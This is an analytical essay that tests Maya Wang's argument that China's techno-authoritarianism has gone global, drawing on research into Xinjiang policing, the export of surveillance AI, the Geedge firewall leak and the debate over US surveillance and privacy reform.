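# Maya Wang's argument that China's techno-authoritarianism has gone global

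## Maya Wang's argument and how it developed

Techno-authoritarianism is top-down rule that uses technology to monitor people and steer their behaviour, without free elections, courts or press to check it. Maya Wang, a China specialist at the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, wrote about China's version in *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global*, published in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* on 8 April 2021. Wang (2021) argued that Chinese surveillance technology was spreading abroad along with the Chinese state's values, and that the United States could offer a convincing alternative only if it first protected privacy at home. Washington had by then restricted several Chinese technology companies, citing security and human rights. Wang shared the worry about China but thought the United States' own record weakened its response.

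Wang is now deputy director of Human Rights Watch's Asia Division, according to her staff page, *Maya Wang*. In the years before the article, she was a senior China researcher there. She has also written on torture, arbitrary detention, disability rights and women's rights. Two police data systems that she and her colleagues investigated shaped her view of what the Chinese state wants from technology.

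### Police Cloud and the Xinjiang platform

Police Cloud is a project of China's Ministry of Public Security, which in 2015 ordered the police to pool their records in provincial databases. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) is based on tender documents that police bureaus in Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin issued between 2015 and September 2017. In the city of Weihai, the police planned to combine 63 types of their own data with 115 types from 43 other departments and industries, including patients' illnesses and the declared contents of parcels. Much of this data is linked to people's national identity numbers, so officers can look for ties between people. In Jinan, for example, they can search for anyone who has visited an internet café with a person of concern more than twice.

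The ministry lists "focus personnel" for special attention, including petitioners (people who complain to the government, usually about official abuses) and people with mental health problems. Tianjin's tender adds people with "extreme thoughts" and Uyghurs from southern Xinjiang. Tenders show what the police wanted to buy, which may differ from what they got. Chinese academics described agencies that resisted sharing data, records that did not match and a shortage of officers who could analyse them.

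The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, does similar work in Xinjiang, the north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Human Rights Watch first reported on it in *China* (2018). The platform takes in data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones, along with bank, health and legal records and officials' notes from home visits. It sends officials lists of names, which they are supposed to follow up the same day. These lists help to decide who is detained, and some of the people on them end up in "political education" camps without charge or trial. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the IJOP and Police Cloud are related.

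Human Rights Watch learned more about the platform from the mobile app that officials in Xinjiang use to communicate with it. The organization obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in May 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credits the report to Wang in its profile *Maya Wang*. Officials use the app to enter personal data, report anything suspicious and receive "investigative missions" from the central system. Grounds for suspicion include using unusually large amounts of electricity, having a phone that goes off the network, habitually avoiding the front door, and using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp.

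Much of this seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the servers, so they could not see how the central system worked or tell how far it used big data algorithms, if at all.

A leaked spreadsheet later tied alerts from the IJOP, the platform Wang had studied, to named detainees. It lists more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the system had apparently flagged. Its source is anonymous, but Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes the entry for one woman, "Ms. T", which gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason and records four calls from a foreign number. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of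 the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of violence. An official who had worked with the system told the organisation that quotas led to random arrests, and that tired staff later cleared alerts by asking villagers leading questions.

### What she means by techno-authoritarianism

In the 2021 article, which Human Rights Watch republished in full, Wang describes a form of authoritarianism that "marries social control and efficiency". The emphasis on efficiency distinguishes her idea from older pictures of a police state. She argues that the Chinese government wants to meet people's material needs and have a loyal, responsive bureaucracy, and that it hopes technology will let it do both without elections, a free press or independent courts.

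Her best examples are therefore of the state watching its own staff. Chinese officials have long ignored orders from the capital, and Wang quotes a proverb that the mountains are high and the emperor is far away. In 2019 the government made cadres (its officials and Party functionaries) download an app called "Study Xi, Strong Nation" to study the leader's doctrine, take quizzes and compete with one another. Cadres in the poverty-relief campaign record the incomes, disabilities and bank account numbers of poor households, while the state tracks the cadres by GPS to make sure they do their rounds. The IJOP app likewise monitors the officers who use it to collect information. It logs their location with each submission and gives them a score that their supervisors can see.

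Techno-authoritarianism covers more than censorship and police surveillance. China's Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, limits what people can read but does little to make a village official turn up for work. Wang also counts the central bank's digital currency, which lets the authorities watch and control payments, although it isn't part of the police's apparatus. She includes safe cities too, which are packages of cameras, sensors and a command centre for watching public space. The Chinese ones are meant to predict fires and natural disasters as well as dissent. By this definition, monitoring technology such as a camera is techno-authoritarian only under a government that nobody can vote out, sue or expose.

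### The four premises

The case in *Foreign Affairs* comes down to four premises.

1. Chinese technology is spreading because it works and buyers can afford it. Wang's examples include Huawei's 5G equipment, TikTok, Alibaba's growing business in Southeast Asia and WeChat, the app on which much of the Chinese diaspora depends. Her word for the whole set of Chinese-made networks, apps, devices and platforms, state-owned or private, is the "technosphere". She also mentions internet sovereignty, the doctrine that a state may delimit and control the internet within its borders, which she says has inspired governments from Egypt to Thailand.

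2. The technology carries the Chinese state's values, because its makers cannot refuse the state and nobody can hold them to account. The state owns some of the companies. Wang calls the private ones "highly susceptible" to its pressure, which is a little weaker than saying that they can never refuse. Without a free press or the rule of law, outsiders struggle to find out what any of them do. The buyer gets control and efficiency, and China gets influence and data.

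3. The United States is no convincing alternative while it and its companies also surveil. Wang points to American mass surveillance, to companies that offer free services and exploit their users' data, and to pressure from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, for access to encrypted messages. To much of the world, she writes, the contest looks like "evil versus evil".

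4. Washington should therefore reform itself first, and then press with its allies for binding rules. At home that means changing surveillance law, regulating what companies do with personal data and perhaps banning police use of facial recognition. Abroad it means enforceable obligations in place of loose ethical principles. One of these would be human rights due diligence, a company's duty to find, prevent and account for harm to human rights in its operations and sales.

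The argument depends most on its second premise, which has the least support. If Beijing can pressure a company, the company's foreign customers have good reason to fear for the data that passes through its equipment. But this does not show that a city in Ecuador that buys the company's cameras will govern more like China. Wang connects the two points with the phrase "in other words" and gives no example of a government that ruled differently after buying such equipment. The article describes Egypt and Thailand as admirers of a doctrine, which a government can adopt without buying anything.

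Wang's remedy may also not fully address the problem she describes. If governments choose Chinese systems because they work and cost little, a new US privacy law would not change the price or the performance. She partly answers this by proposing that the United States and its allies provide an uncensored internet as an alternative to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for building and financing digital infrastructure abroad, and back a 5G supplier that meets human rights standards. She does not say who would pay. She would also have Washington consider sanctions on companies that help Chinese surveillance while the reforms at home are still under way, so those reforms do not strictly have to come "first".

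### How the emphasis moved, 2018 to 2026

Wang was at first somewhat sceptical of China's surveillance capabilities. In Human Rights Watch's *China's Bumbling Police State* (2018) she called them "more fearsome in theory than in practice". Police databases were incomplete and incompatible, and people found ways round them. One woman under house arrest in Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that her minders photographed her doing various activities around the house, went home, and later sent the pictures to their superiors as if they had been taken on different days. At the time, Wang was worried about technology flowing into China rather than out of it, and she wanted governments to trace and restrict what was reaching the Chinese police.

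The following year, in *Data Leviathan*, published in The New York Review of Books, she and Kenneth Roth, then executive director of Human Rights Watch, considered what China's surveillance could mean for other countries. They saw in Xinjiang a new totalitarianism built on the collection and analysis of personal information, and they expected other governments to emulate it. They focused on the danger of imitation and said almost nothing about Chinese companies selling abroad. They proposed strong privacy standards, backed by enough governments to stigmatise the worst intrusions, much as the 1997 treaty stigmatised landmines even though China, Russia and the United States stayed out. They already faulted the American government for its minimalist view of privacy, and still thought that many of the Chinese systems did not work as intended.

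In the 2021 article, Wang still fears the spread of Chinese methods, but she now argues that they spread through ordinary purchases of networks and apps. In her 2019 account, a foreign government had to deliberately copy them. The 2021 article omits the doubts about performance that she raised in both earlier essays.

Wang wrote "Where Are the Techno-Democracies?" with Frederike Kaltheuner and Deborah Brown for the fall 2022 issue of the journal *Democracy*, and Human Rights Watch republished it. The three caution against overstating the technosphere's prowess and mention that Chinese police have trouble joining up their data. But they mainly criticize how the United States portrays itself, arguing that talk of values hides realpolitik and protectionism. American officials worry about TikTok, yet data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, offer sensitive information on virtually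 everyone in the country. They also reject the assumption that technology from a democracy inherently respects rights, since North American companies reportedly helped build the Great Firewall. And they doubt that "democratic values" in a product can replace oversight of the people who use it.

That second objection also applies to Wang's own argument from the year before. If being American doesn't make a device respect rights, then being Chinese isn't enough to make it authoritarian. In the 2022 essay, Wang keeps to the narrower and safer claim that Chinese companies are open to state pressure "to varying degrees" and are exceptionally hard to investigate. She does not repeat her earlier sentence about Beijing's values permeating the technosphere.

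Wang also corrects the name of a navigation system in the 2022 essay. In the republished 2021 text, she credits "Baidu", a Chinese internet company, with a system that prevails over the American GPS in more than 160 countries. The system is BeiDou, China's satellite network. Wang does not explain in either text by what measure it "prevails".

In May 2023 Wang, Kaltheuner and Amanda Klasing went further in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Human Rights Watch republished. They called the framing of democracy against authoritarianism flawed and dangerous for human rights everywhere, whereas two years earlier Wang had described the rivalry as a battle over values and urged Washington to fight it better. They argued that this framing plays down abuses inside the United States and leaves out Western influence on Chinese policing. British police pioneered the intelligence-led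 model that China's police adopted, and Landasoft, a supplier to the Xinjiang police, says openly that it wants to be the "Palantir of China", after the American data-analysis company.

The three wrote that China and the United States differ in the legal and political setting in which the technology operates. The Chinese Communist Party controls the courts, the police and the media, whereas American agencies have more scattered powers and answer, at least ostensibly, to judges, elected representatives and a free press. This distinction fits Wang's definition of techno-authoritarianism better than her second premise did, because it puts the danger in missing checks on power rather than in the equipment. It also leaves room for their odd suggestion that Washington might take some guidance from Beijing, whose Personal Information Protection Law limits what private companies, though not the police,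 may do with personal data. By then, the demands for change in the United States had also become more specific. The 2021 article asks for surveillance reform without naming Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. The essays of 2022 and 2023 both call for the section's repeal.

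From 2024 to 2026 there is little from Wang on the export of surveillance. Her comment on Human Rights Watch's review of 2025, which appears in Voice for Tibet's *China deepened nationwide repression in 2025, says Human Rights Watch report*, concerns repression inside China. She was an outside reviewer for *The party's AI* (Robin, Attrill and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese AI and human rights by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. Her most relevant remarks come from June 2025, when the journalist Megan Stack interviewed her for a *New York Times* opinion piece, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Can we see our future in China's cameras?* (2025). "The really powerful thing is when personal data get integrated," Wang told her, giving Police Cloud as the example. Stack was writing about the United States, where officials were moving to combine records from separate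 federal agencies.

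## Does Chinese surveillance technology carry a way of governing with it?

Wang's claim that techno-authoritarianism has "gone global" could mean any of three things: Chinese companies sell surveillance equipment abroad; foreign governments copy Chinese methods, laws and doctrines, such as internet sovereignty; or governments become more authoritarian because they bought the equipment. Wang asserts the first two. She hints at the third when she writes that Chinese technology "carries with it a set of values", and that surveillance is increasingly a fact of life in countries that have adopted the technology, "from Ecuador to Kyrgyzstan". But a country can have more surveillance without becoming a different kind of government.

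Sales records are enough to test the first claim, but the third is much harder to test because researchers have to estimate how a government would have behaved if it hadn't bought the technology.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a record of international sales of surveillance AI, software that automatically identifies or tracks people, chiefly through facial recognition and video analysis. Trade statistics have no category for AI, so they collected company announcements and news reports. They began with the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, then searched for sales by 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China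 had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

China exports so many kinds of goods that its lead in surveillance AI might not reflect any specialisation. The authors compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods that stand in for other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics, though some categories, such as steam turbines, are a loose fit. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one had sold the other anything in each category. Among exporters other than China, a sale of surveillance AI was about 36 percentage points less likely than a sale in another frontier category. For China, it was about 12 points more likely. Both figures adjust for the countries' GDP and the distance between them. China therefore seems to specialise in surveillance AI, at least in the sales that companies announce.

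The buyers matter more for Wang's argument. The paper splits the 100 largest economies into strong democracies and the rest, using a standard rating of political regimes. The average strong democracy had 18.2 surveillance AI deals, 1.6 of them (about 9%) with Chinese companies. The average autocracy or weak democracy had 8.5 deals, 2.2 of them (about 26%) with Chinese companies. Most of that gap in China's share exists because non-Chinese suppliers made fewer deals with the less democratic buyers, an average of 6.3 compared with 16.6 for strong democracies. Chinese companies made only 0.6 more. Non-Chinese suppliers still accounted for about three in four deals with the less democratic buyers.

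Strong democracies also tend to be richer, so a regression on Chinese exports alone controls for the buyer's GDP and its distance from China. Relative to its exports of other frontier technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy (a coefficient of 0.222, with a standard error of 0.103). The same calculation for American exports gives -0.015, indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the Chinese estimate runs from about 2 to 42 points, so the bias towards less democratic buyers is probably real but could be small. Chinese aid does not explain the bias. Neither do the limits that Microsoft, IBM and Google have put on their own sales, because the bias also appears, more weakly, in deals made before the first of those limits began in 2018.

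Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal that year. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in strong democracies or in purchases from the United States. Their measure of unrest is very broad and counts news reports of "demands" and "disapproval" along with protests and violence. But imports of Chinese weapons follow a similar pattern and Chinese construction projects do not, which suggests that these governments were looking for means of control.

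It is less clear whether the purchases then make a government more repressive. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections between 2005–2007 and about 2020. The authors suggest that both the purchases and the decline may follow from a regime's move towards tighter control, and they don't treat one as the cause of the other. Their figures for American technology fit that explanation. Purchases from the United States in years of unrest go with a decline of similar size (-0.67, against -0.56 for China), though the estimate is noisier. This makes it less likely that the decline comes from Chinese values embedded in the equipment.

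In the 2023 abstract of their paper, Beraja and colleagues warned that Chinese exports can "enhance and beget more autocracies abroad". The 2025 version drops that phrase from the abstract but keeps a softer form of it in the introduction. The *American Economic Review* has invited them to resubmit the paper, according to Kao's website.

Carter and Carter come closer to measuring an effect in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a study of whether Huawei's technology transfers help governments expand digital surveillance, shut down or filter the internet, and punish people for what they post. They compared each recipient with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries used to estimate what would have happened without the transfer. The effect depended on the recipient's existing political institutions.

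Announcements of deals leave out secret sales, and American companies may be more reluctant than Chinese ones to publicise a sale to an autocrat. Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they left the United States out of their comparisons, but that cannot make up for sales that nobody reported. The data also don't show how many cameras a city received or what the police did with them. Only about 5% of the deals have a known price. Among those, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median for other exporters was $21.5 million. These prices offer little support for Wang's claim, part of her first premise, that Chinese technology spreads because buyers can afford it, although a Chinese contract might buy more equipment for the same money.

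### A firewall for export

The case of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, provides better evidence of what happens after a sale. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall. More than 100,000 of the company's internal documents leaked, including source code, support tickets and staff notes. Journalists and human rights groups spent almost a year examining them and published their findings in September 2025, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The full set became public the same month.

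Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, hardware and software that internet providers install in their data centres. It uses deep packet inspection, examining the contents and patterns of internet traffic as well as its destination. According to Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), the gateway can allow or block more than 1,000 applications and decrypt some encrypted traffic. When it cannot decrypt traffic, it still records metadata, such as which sites a person visits. It can also locate mobile users in real time through the cell their phone is connected to. A companion program, Cyber Narrator, helps officials find VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting. Global Voices adds that the system can cut off the internet, flood websites with traffic to knock them offline, and infect users with malware.

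InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leak, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth country it could not identify. Kazakhstan was the first client. Citing a later InterSecLab investigation, Hioe (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company ADLINK supplied Geedge with 1,708 network appliances for use there in 2019 and 2020. Work in Ethiopia began around 2021, after war broke out in Tigray. In Myanmar, Geedge ran a pilot in 2022, the year after the military coup. The documents list installations in 26 data centres belonging to 13 providers.

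These customers get technology very close to what China uses at home. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the gateway from the leaked code and found the same quirks in the Great Firewall, as they report in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. Cimpanu (2026) writes in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the match covers one of the three known filters of its kind. GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* documents that many of Geedge's engineers came from Mesalab, a laboratory at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

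China also benefits from these exports, as Wang said it would. Geedge employees in China manage the foreign systems remotely, and the company shares data about its clients' internet users with students at Mesalab. It also keeps a database of VPN addresses from all its deployments, so an address found in one country can be blocked in the others almost immediately. Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, describe each customer as contributing to a shared pool of intelligence on how people evade censorship. This is good evidence for the part of Wang's second premise about data and influence.

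The evidence that Geedge exports a way of governing is weaker. Tong and Cai argue that governments which adopt the system bring their idea of normal internet governance into line with Beijing's. But they also note that the clients had long records of censorship, and that Geedge's interface lets local staff set their own blocking rules. Fang has said he founded the company in response to Beijing's "go global" policy, which encourages businesses to invest overseas. Even so, Tong and Cai found no explicit directives from the Chinese state in the leak.

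The best example of a Chinese company supplying a method along with its product comes from Myanmar. Geedge gave the junta a list of 55 apps to block first, including Signal and popular VPNs, and its technicians showed officials how to block them. However, the generals had already seized power and were arresting their opponents. Justice For Myanmar argues that Geedge's system makes it easier for them to track down, torture and kill activists. That is plausible, though Tong and Cai wrote in December 2025 that there was not yet direct evidence of its use against particular people. Justice For Myanmar does connect data from Telenor, a Norwegian company, to the arrest and execution of two pro-democracy activists.

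Pakistan's firewall is even harder to attribute to Chinese values, because the government was already buying censorship technology from a democracy before a Chinese company sold it an upgrade. It set up the national firewall in 2018 with technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Sandvine withdrew in 2023 under pressure from US sanctions, and the Chinese company Geedge replaced it, at first reusing some of Sandvine's equipment. The new version is better at detecting VPNs. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) identifies Pakistan's telecommunications regulator as the firewall's operator.

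Some of the upgrade comes from outside China. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces hardware to Niagara Networks in the United States and software to Thales in France. Niagara told Reuters that it follows American export rules, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. Amnesty says that Geedge's machines will not run without the Thales software, which manages licences, but Thales says that the machines don't depend on it and that it has nothing to do with surveillance. Pakistan's separate phone-tapping system, which can monitor more than four million people at once, uses technology from the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion.

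### Ecuador and Kyrgyzstan

Wang says countries ranging from Ecuador to Kyrgyzstan have adopted Chinese surveillance technology. It isn't clear that either government became more authoritarian as a result.

Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the Chinese state-owned company CEIEC and Huawei built a national surveillance network in Ecuador. CEIEC later supplied a location-tracking system to Myanmar's junta, and Fang Binxing was chief scientist at CEIEC's parent company. A New York Times investigation, which the blogger pbokelly (2019) excerpts in *Made in China, Exported to the World*, presented Ecuador as an example of how other governments apply and "sometimes" abuse technology built for China's political system. That is reason to think the network did harm. But it did not keep Rafael Correa's movement in power, though his government had bought it. On 11 April 2021, three days after Wang's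 article appeared, Ecuadorians elected Guillermo Lasso, a conservative, over the candidate Correa backed.

On the same day, Kyrgyz voters approved a constitution that gave their president more power. The political crisis before the vote is a more obvious explanation for this than Chinese surveillance technology, although the result seems to fit the third claim much better. Protests over a disputed election had forced out the previous president in October 2020 and brought his successor, Sadyr Japarov, to power. Any Chinese surveillance technology the police had by then did not prevent the uprising. Peeters, in *Exporting Surveillance*, argues instead that dependence on Chinese networks leaves Central Asian governments, including Kyrgyzstan's, more open to pressure from Beijing. That could be true even if the police treat people no differently from before.

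### Demand, headcounts and performance

The political scientist Sheena Greitens argued in 2020 that adoption has both "push" factors, from Chinese strategy, and "pull" factors, from buyers' own needs, such as reducing high crime. Trade data support her point about demand, but crime doesn't always fit as the motive. Countries with no domestic investment in AI buy more surveillance AI from China, which may just mean that they can't make their own. A need to fight ordinary crime would not obviously explain why autocracies buy more in years of political unrest and strong democracies don't.

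Greitens's point is less of a problem for Wang than for the view that the exports are purely Beijing's plan, because Wang already assumes in her first premise that buyers want what the technology does. But if local demand explains most purchases, it may also explain much of the repression that follows, and a government that cannot buy from China will look elsewhere. Pakistan made the reverse switch, from a Canadian supplier to a Chinese one, for the same purpose.

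People who warn about Chinese surveillance technology often say that at least 80 countries have adopted it. The figure appears, for example, in a statement from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2023). It counts countries with Chinese police and surveillance technology, so a country with one airport camera system counts as much as a country with a nationwide network. It does not measure how police use the equipment or whether they behave differently because of it. An earlier count by Freedom House, a pro-democracy research group, found Chinese intelligent monitoring systems in 18 countries, including Germany.

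Freedom House also found that 36 countries had received training in subjects such as "public opinion guidance", usually a euphemism for censorship. That is twice as many as were using the equipment, so Chinese methods can apparently spread without it. CNAS considers the spread of Chinese-style laws and norms more troubling than the spread of the hardware. This supports Wang's point about internet sovereignty, though the countries that received training may not have adopted what they were taught.

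Finally, the technology may work less well than its sellers promise. In a 2018 article for Human Rights Watch, Wang quoted a researcher working for the Chinese police who complained that people speculated about big data far more than they used it. If Chinese police struggled with these systems, foreign police may do no better. The Geedge code gives some support to this view. Cimpanu reports that it is as insecure and badly written as Western equivalents, and that in one case an update to a list of apps made a core program restart.

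Later evidence from China is less reassuring. In an earlier study that Kao summarises, the same four economists found that local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more facial recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Censorship seems to have become more effective too, judging by ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China's VPN Crackdown* (2026). But China can assign enormous numbers of people to work alongside its technology. Wang wrote in 2018 that one programme in Xinjiang required 1.1 million officials to stay with Muslim families and monitor them. A foreign police force that buys the same software needs its own staff to act on the results.

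## Privacy protection in democracies and the case for reform at home

Wang's third premise is that the United States is not a convincing alternative to China while it and its companies also conduct surveillance. She and her co-authors make three charges: democratic governments run mass surveillance, their companies depend on collecting personal data, and Western firms and policing ideas helped build China's system. Good evidence supports all three, although the essays misdescribe the main surveillance law. It is much less clear that US reform would change what other governments buy.

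### Government surveillance and Section 702

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data the United States was collecting. One programme gathered records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended it in 2015, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020, but Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act remained in force. Wang and her Human Rights Watch colleagues called for its repeal in 2022 and 2023 "to end bulk data collection".

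Section 702 relies on a yearly approval instead of individual warrants. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the process. Each year the Director and the Attorney General certify what kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies may seek and set rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what is collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules but does not approve each target. Analysts then choose foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have, receive or pass on foreign intelligence. The government gives an American provider a target's email address or phone number, and the provider must hand over the communications. Four agencies can search these communications, including for Americans who were in touch with a target.

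Bulk collection normally means gathering data without singling out particular people or accounts. By that definition, Section 702 does not allow it. ODNI is not neutral on this question, but the independent Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reached the same conclusion in 2014. Wang and her co-authors use the wrong term, though they are right that the surveillance is extensive. The agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, compared with only 606 under the parts of the Act that require a judge to find probable cause for each target. Anyone who writes to a target may end up in the database too. In *The 702 Ultimatum*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) still calls Section 702 a "mass surveillance authority".

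Wang has now got the repeal she asked for, at least on paper, because Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, its first lapse since Congress enacted it in 2008. Congress had not been persuaded by her view. Talks on an extension broke down over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026).

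Collection has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The court reportedly renewed its approval in March, which lets the agencies continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). After that, they would generally need a court order for each target. Even then, repeal might not end the surveillance, because in June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

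The intelligence chiefs asked Congress in November to restore the power, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill, before a new Congress takes over in January. EPIC, a privacy group, points to three bills that would renew the power with reforms. Critics most want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, but supporters and opponents disagree about what the changes achieved, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*. The FBI searched the data for 7,413 terms linked to Americans in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before.

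Wang also accuses the Five Eyes of pressing companies for "backdoor access to all digital communications". The five governments' public request in October 2020, which India and Japan joined, was narrower. They asked companies to give readable messages to police who have legal authorisation. But if only the sender and the recipient can decrypt a message, the company has nothing readable to hand over. To comply, it would have to weaken the design of the service, which would affect people no court had considered.

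### Personal data for sale

Many American technology companies use people's data to sell advertising, while data brokers sell the data itself. In their 2023 essay, Wang and her Human Rights Watch co-authors cite a 2017 test in which Amnesty International found a list of 1,845,071 supposed Muslims in the United States for sale at $138,380, or about 7.5 cents a name. The test doesn't show that anyone bought the list or that the people on it were Muslim. But a government that wanted to single out Muslims could have started with it, whereas officials in Xinjiang had to gather much of their information through home visits and checkpoints.

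American intelligence agencies also buy commercial data, and a report by ODNI's own advisers, which ODNI released in 2023, describes how widely they do so. Agencies have argued that they need no warrant for information that anyone can buy. They can therefore buy records from brokers that they would otherwise have to ask a judge for.

### American technology in Chinese policing

Wang and her co-authors wrote in 2022 that North American companies had "reportedly" helped build China's surveillance system. Three years later, the Associated Press published much fuller evidence in Kang's (2025) *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, which draws on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases, confidential government and corporate documents, and more than 100 interviews. Kang found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology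 to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over 25 years. German, Japanese and Korean firms played smaller parts. The Lowy Institute's *Digital authoritarianism not just a China problem* adds the Canadian company Nortel, whose technology helped Chinese security agencies intercept phone calls and track internet users.

One of the companies in the investigation is Landasoft, the Xinjiang police supplier that wanted to be the "Palantir of China". In 2011 IBM acquired i2, software for analysing police intelligence, and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police. Landasoft then made its own version. "The platform is developed based on i2," a project manager wrote in an email. According to Kang, this software powered the IJOP, the platform whose app Wang's team had reverse-engineered. IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of any sale of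 i2 to the Xinjiang police.

The emails came from the freelance journalist Yael Grauer. Reporters checked them against phone numbers and public records, according to The Independent. It is less clear how much of the IJOP was Landasoft's work. *China's Technogenocide*, a student report by Cota, Elkins and colleagues for Campaign for Uyghurs, names a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor as the platform's supplier. Several companies may well have worked on it.

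Kang concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. Much of what they sold was ordinary equipment that almost any large organisation might buy, such as servers, databases and chips. But some companies plainly knew what their customers wanted. An IBM pamphlet from August 2009 cited the previous month's deadly riots in Xinjiang and offered to help the government "ensure urban safety and stability". IBM and the other companies that responded said they had complied with the law. Sales slowed considerably from 2019, after outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang.

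This history supports Wang's third premise but weakens her second, because American software did not make policing in Xinjiang any more liberal.

American AI models provide a newer example. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a suspected China-aligned intelligence operation that had used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises the findings. The operators had Claude write dossiers on religious leaders and on groups that Beijing considers politically sensitive. Their targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, the Tibetan government in exile and Falun Gong practitioners. They also collected floor plans of religious buildings. OpenAI had earlier reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

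Unlike IBM, Anthropic did not set out to sell to Chinese police, and it stopped the operation and published what it found. But to catch such customers, a company has to look at how people use its service, so strict privacy rules would need to allow this.

### Where the other reforms stand

The United States still lacks the general data protection law that Wang wants. The main proposal in 2026 is the Republican-backed SECURE Data Act, which would replace 22 state privacy laws with one national standard. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it in June. Supporters see it as extending what the states already do, while opponents argue that it favours companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. If the critics are right, the bill could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

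Wang sees the rivalry with China as a reason to regulate American companies, while Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for the bill, sees it as a reason for restraint. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate," he said, as the news agency IANS reports in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). "We're competing with China to innovate." But according to the 2023 essay, Beijing justified its own privacy law partly by arguing that users' trust helps a data-driven economy grow. This shows only what Beijing says it believes, but it complicates the argument that competition with China is a reason to leave data unregulated.

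Congress has been more willing to limit data brokers when the buyer is foreign. A 2024 law forbids them to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but it does not stop them from selling the same data to American police. The House passed a bill that year to restrict purchases by government agencies, but the Senate never acted on it. More recent efforts focus on children. In June 2026, members of the House agreed on privacy and data broker provisions for a children's internet safety bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). In September, a subcommittee set aside a social media ban for children and advanced a parental consent rule instead, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

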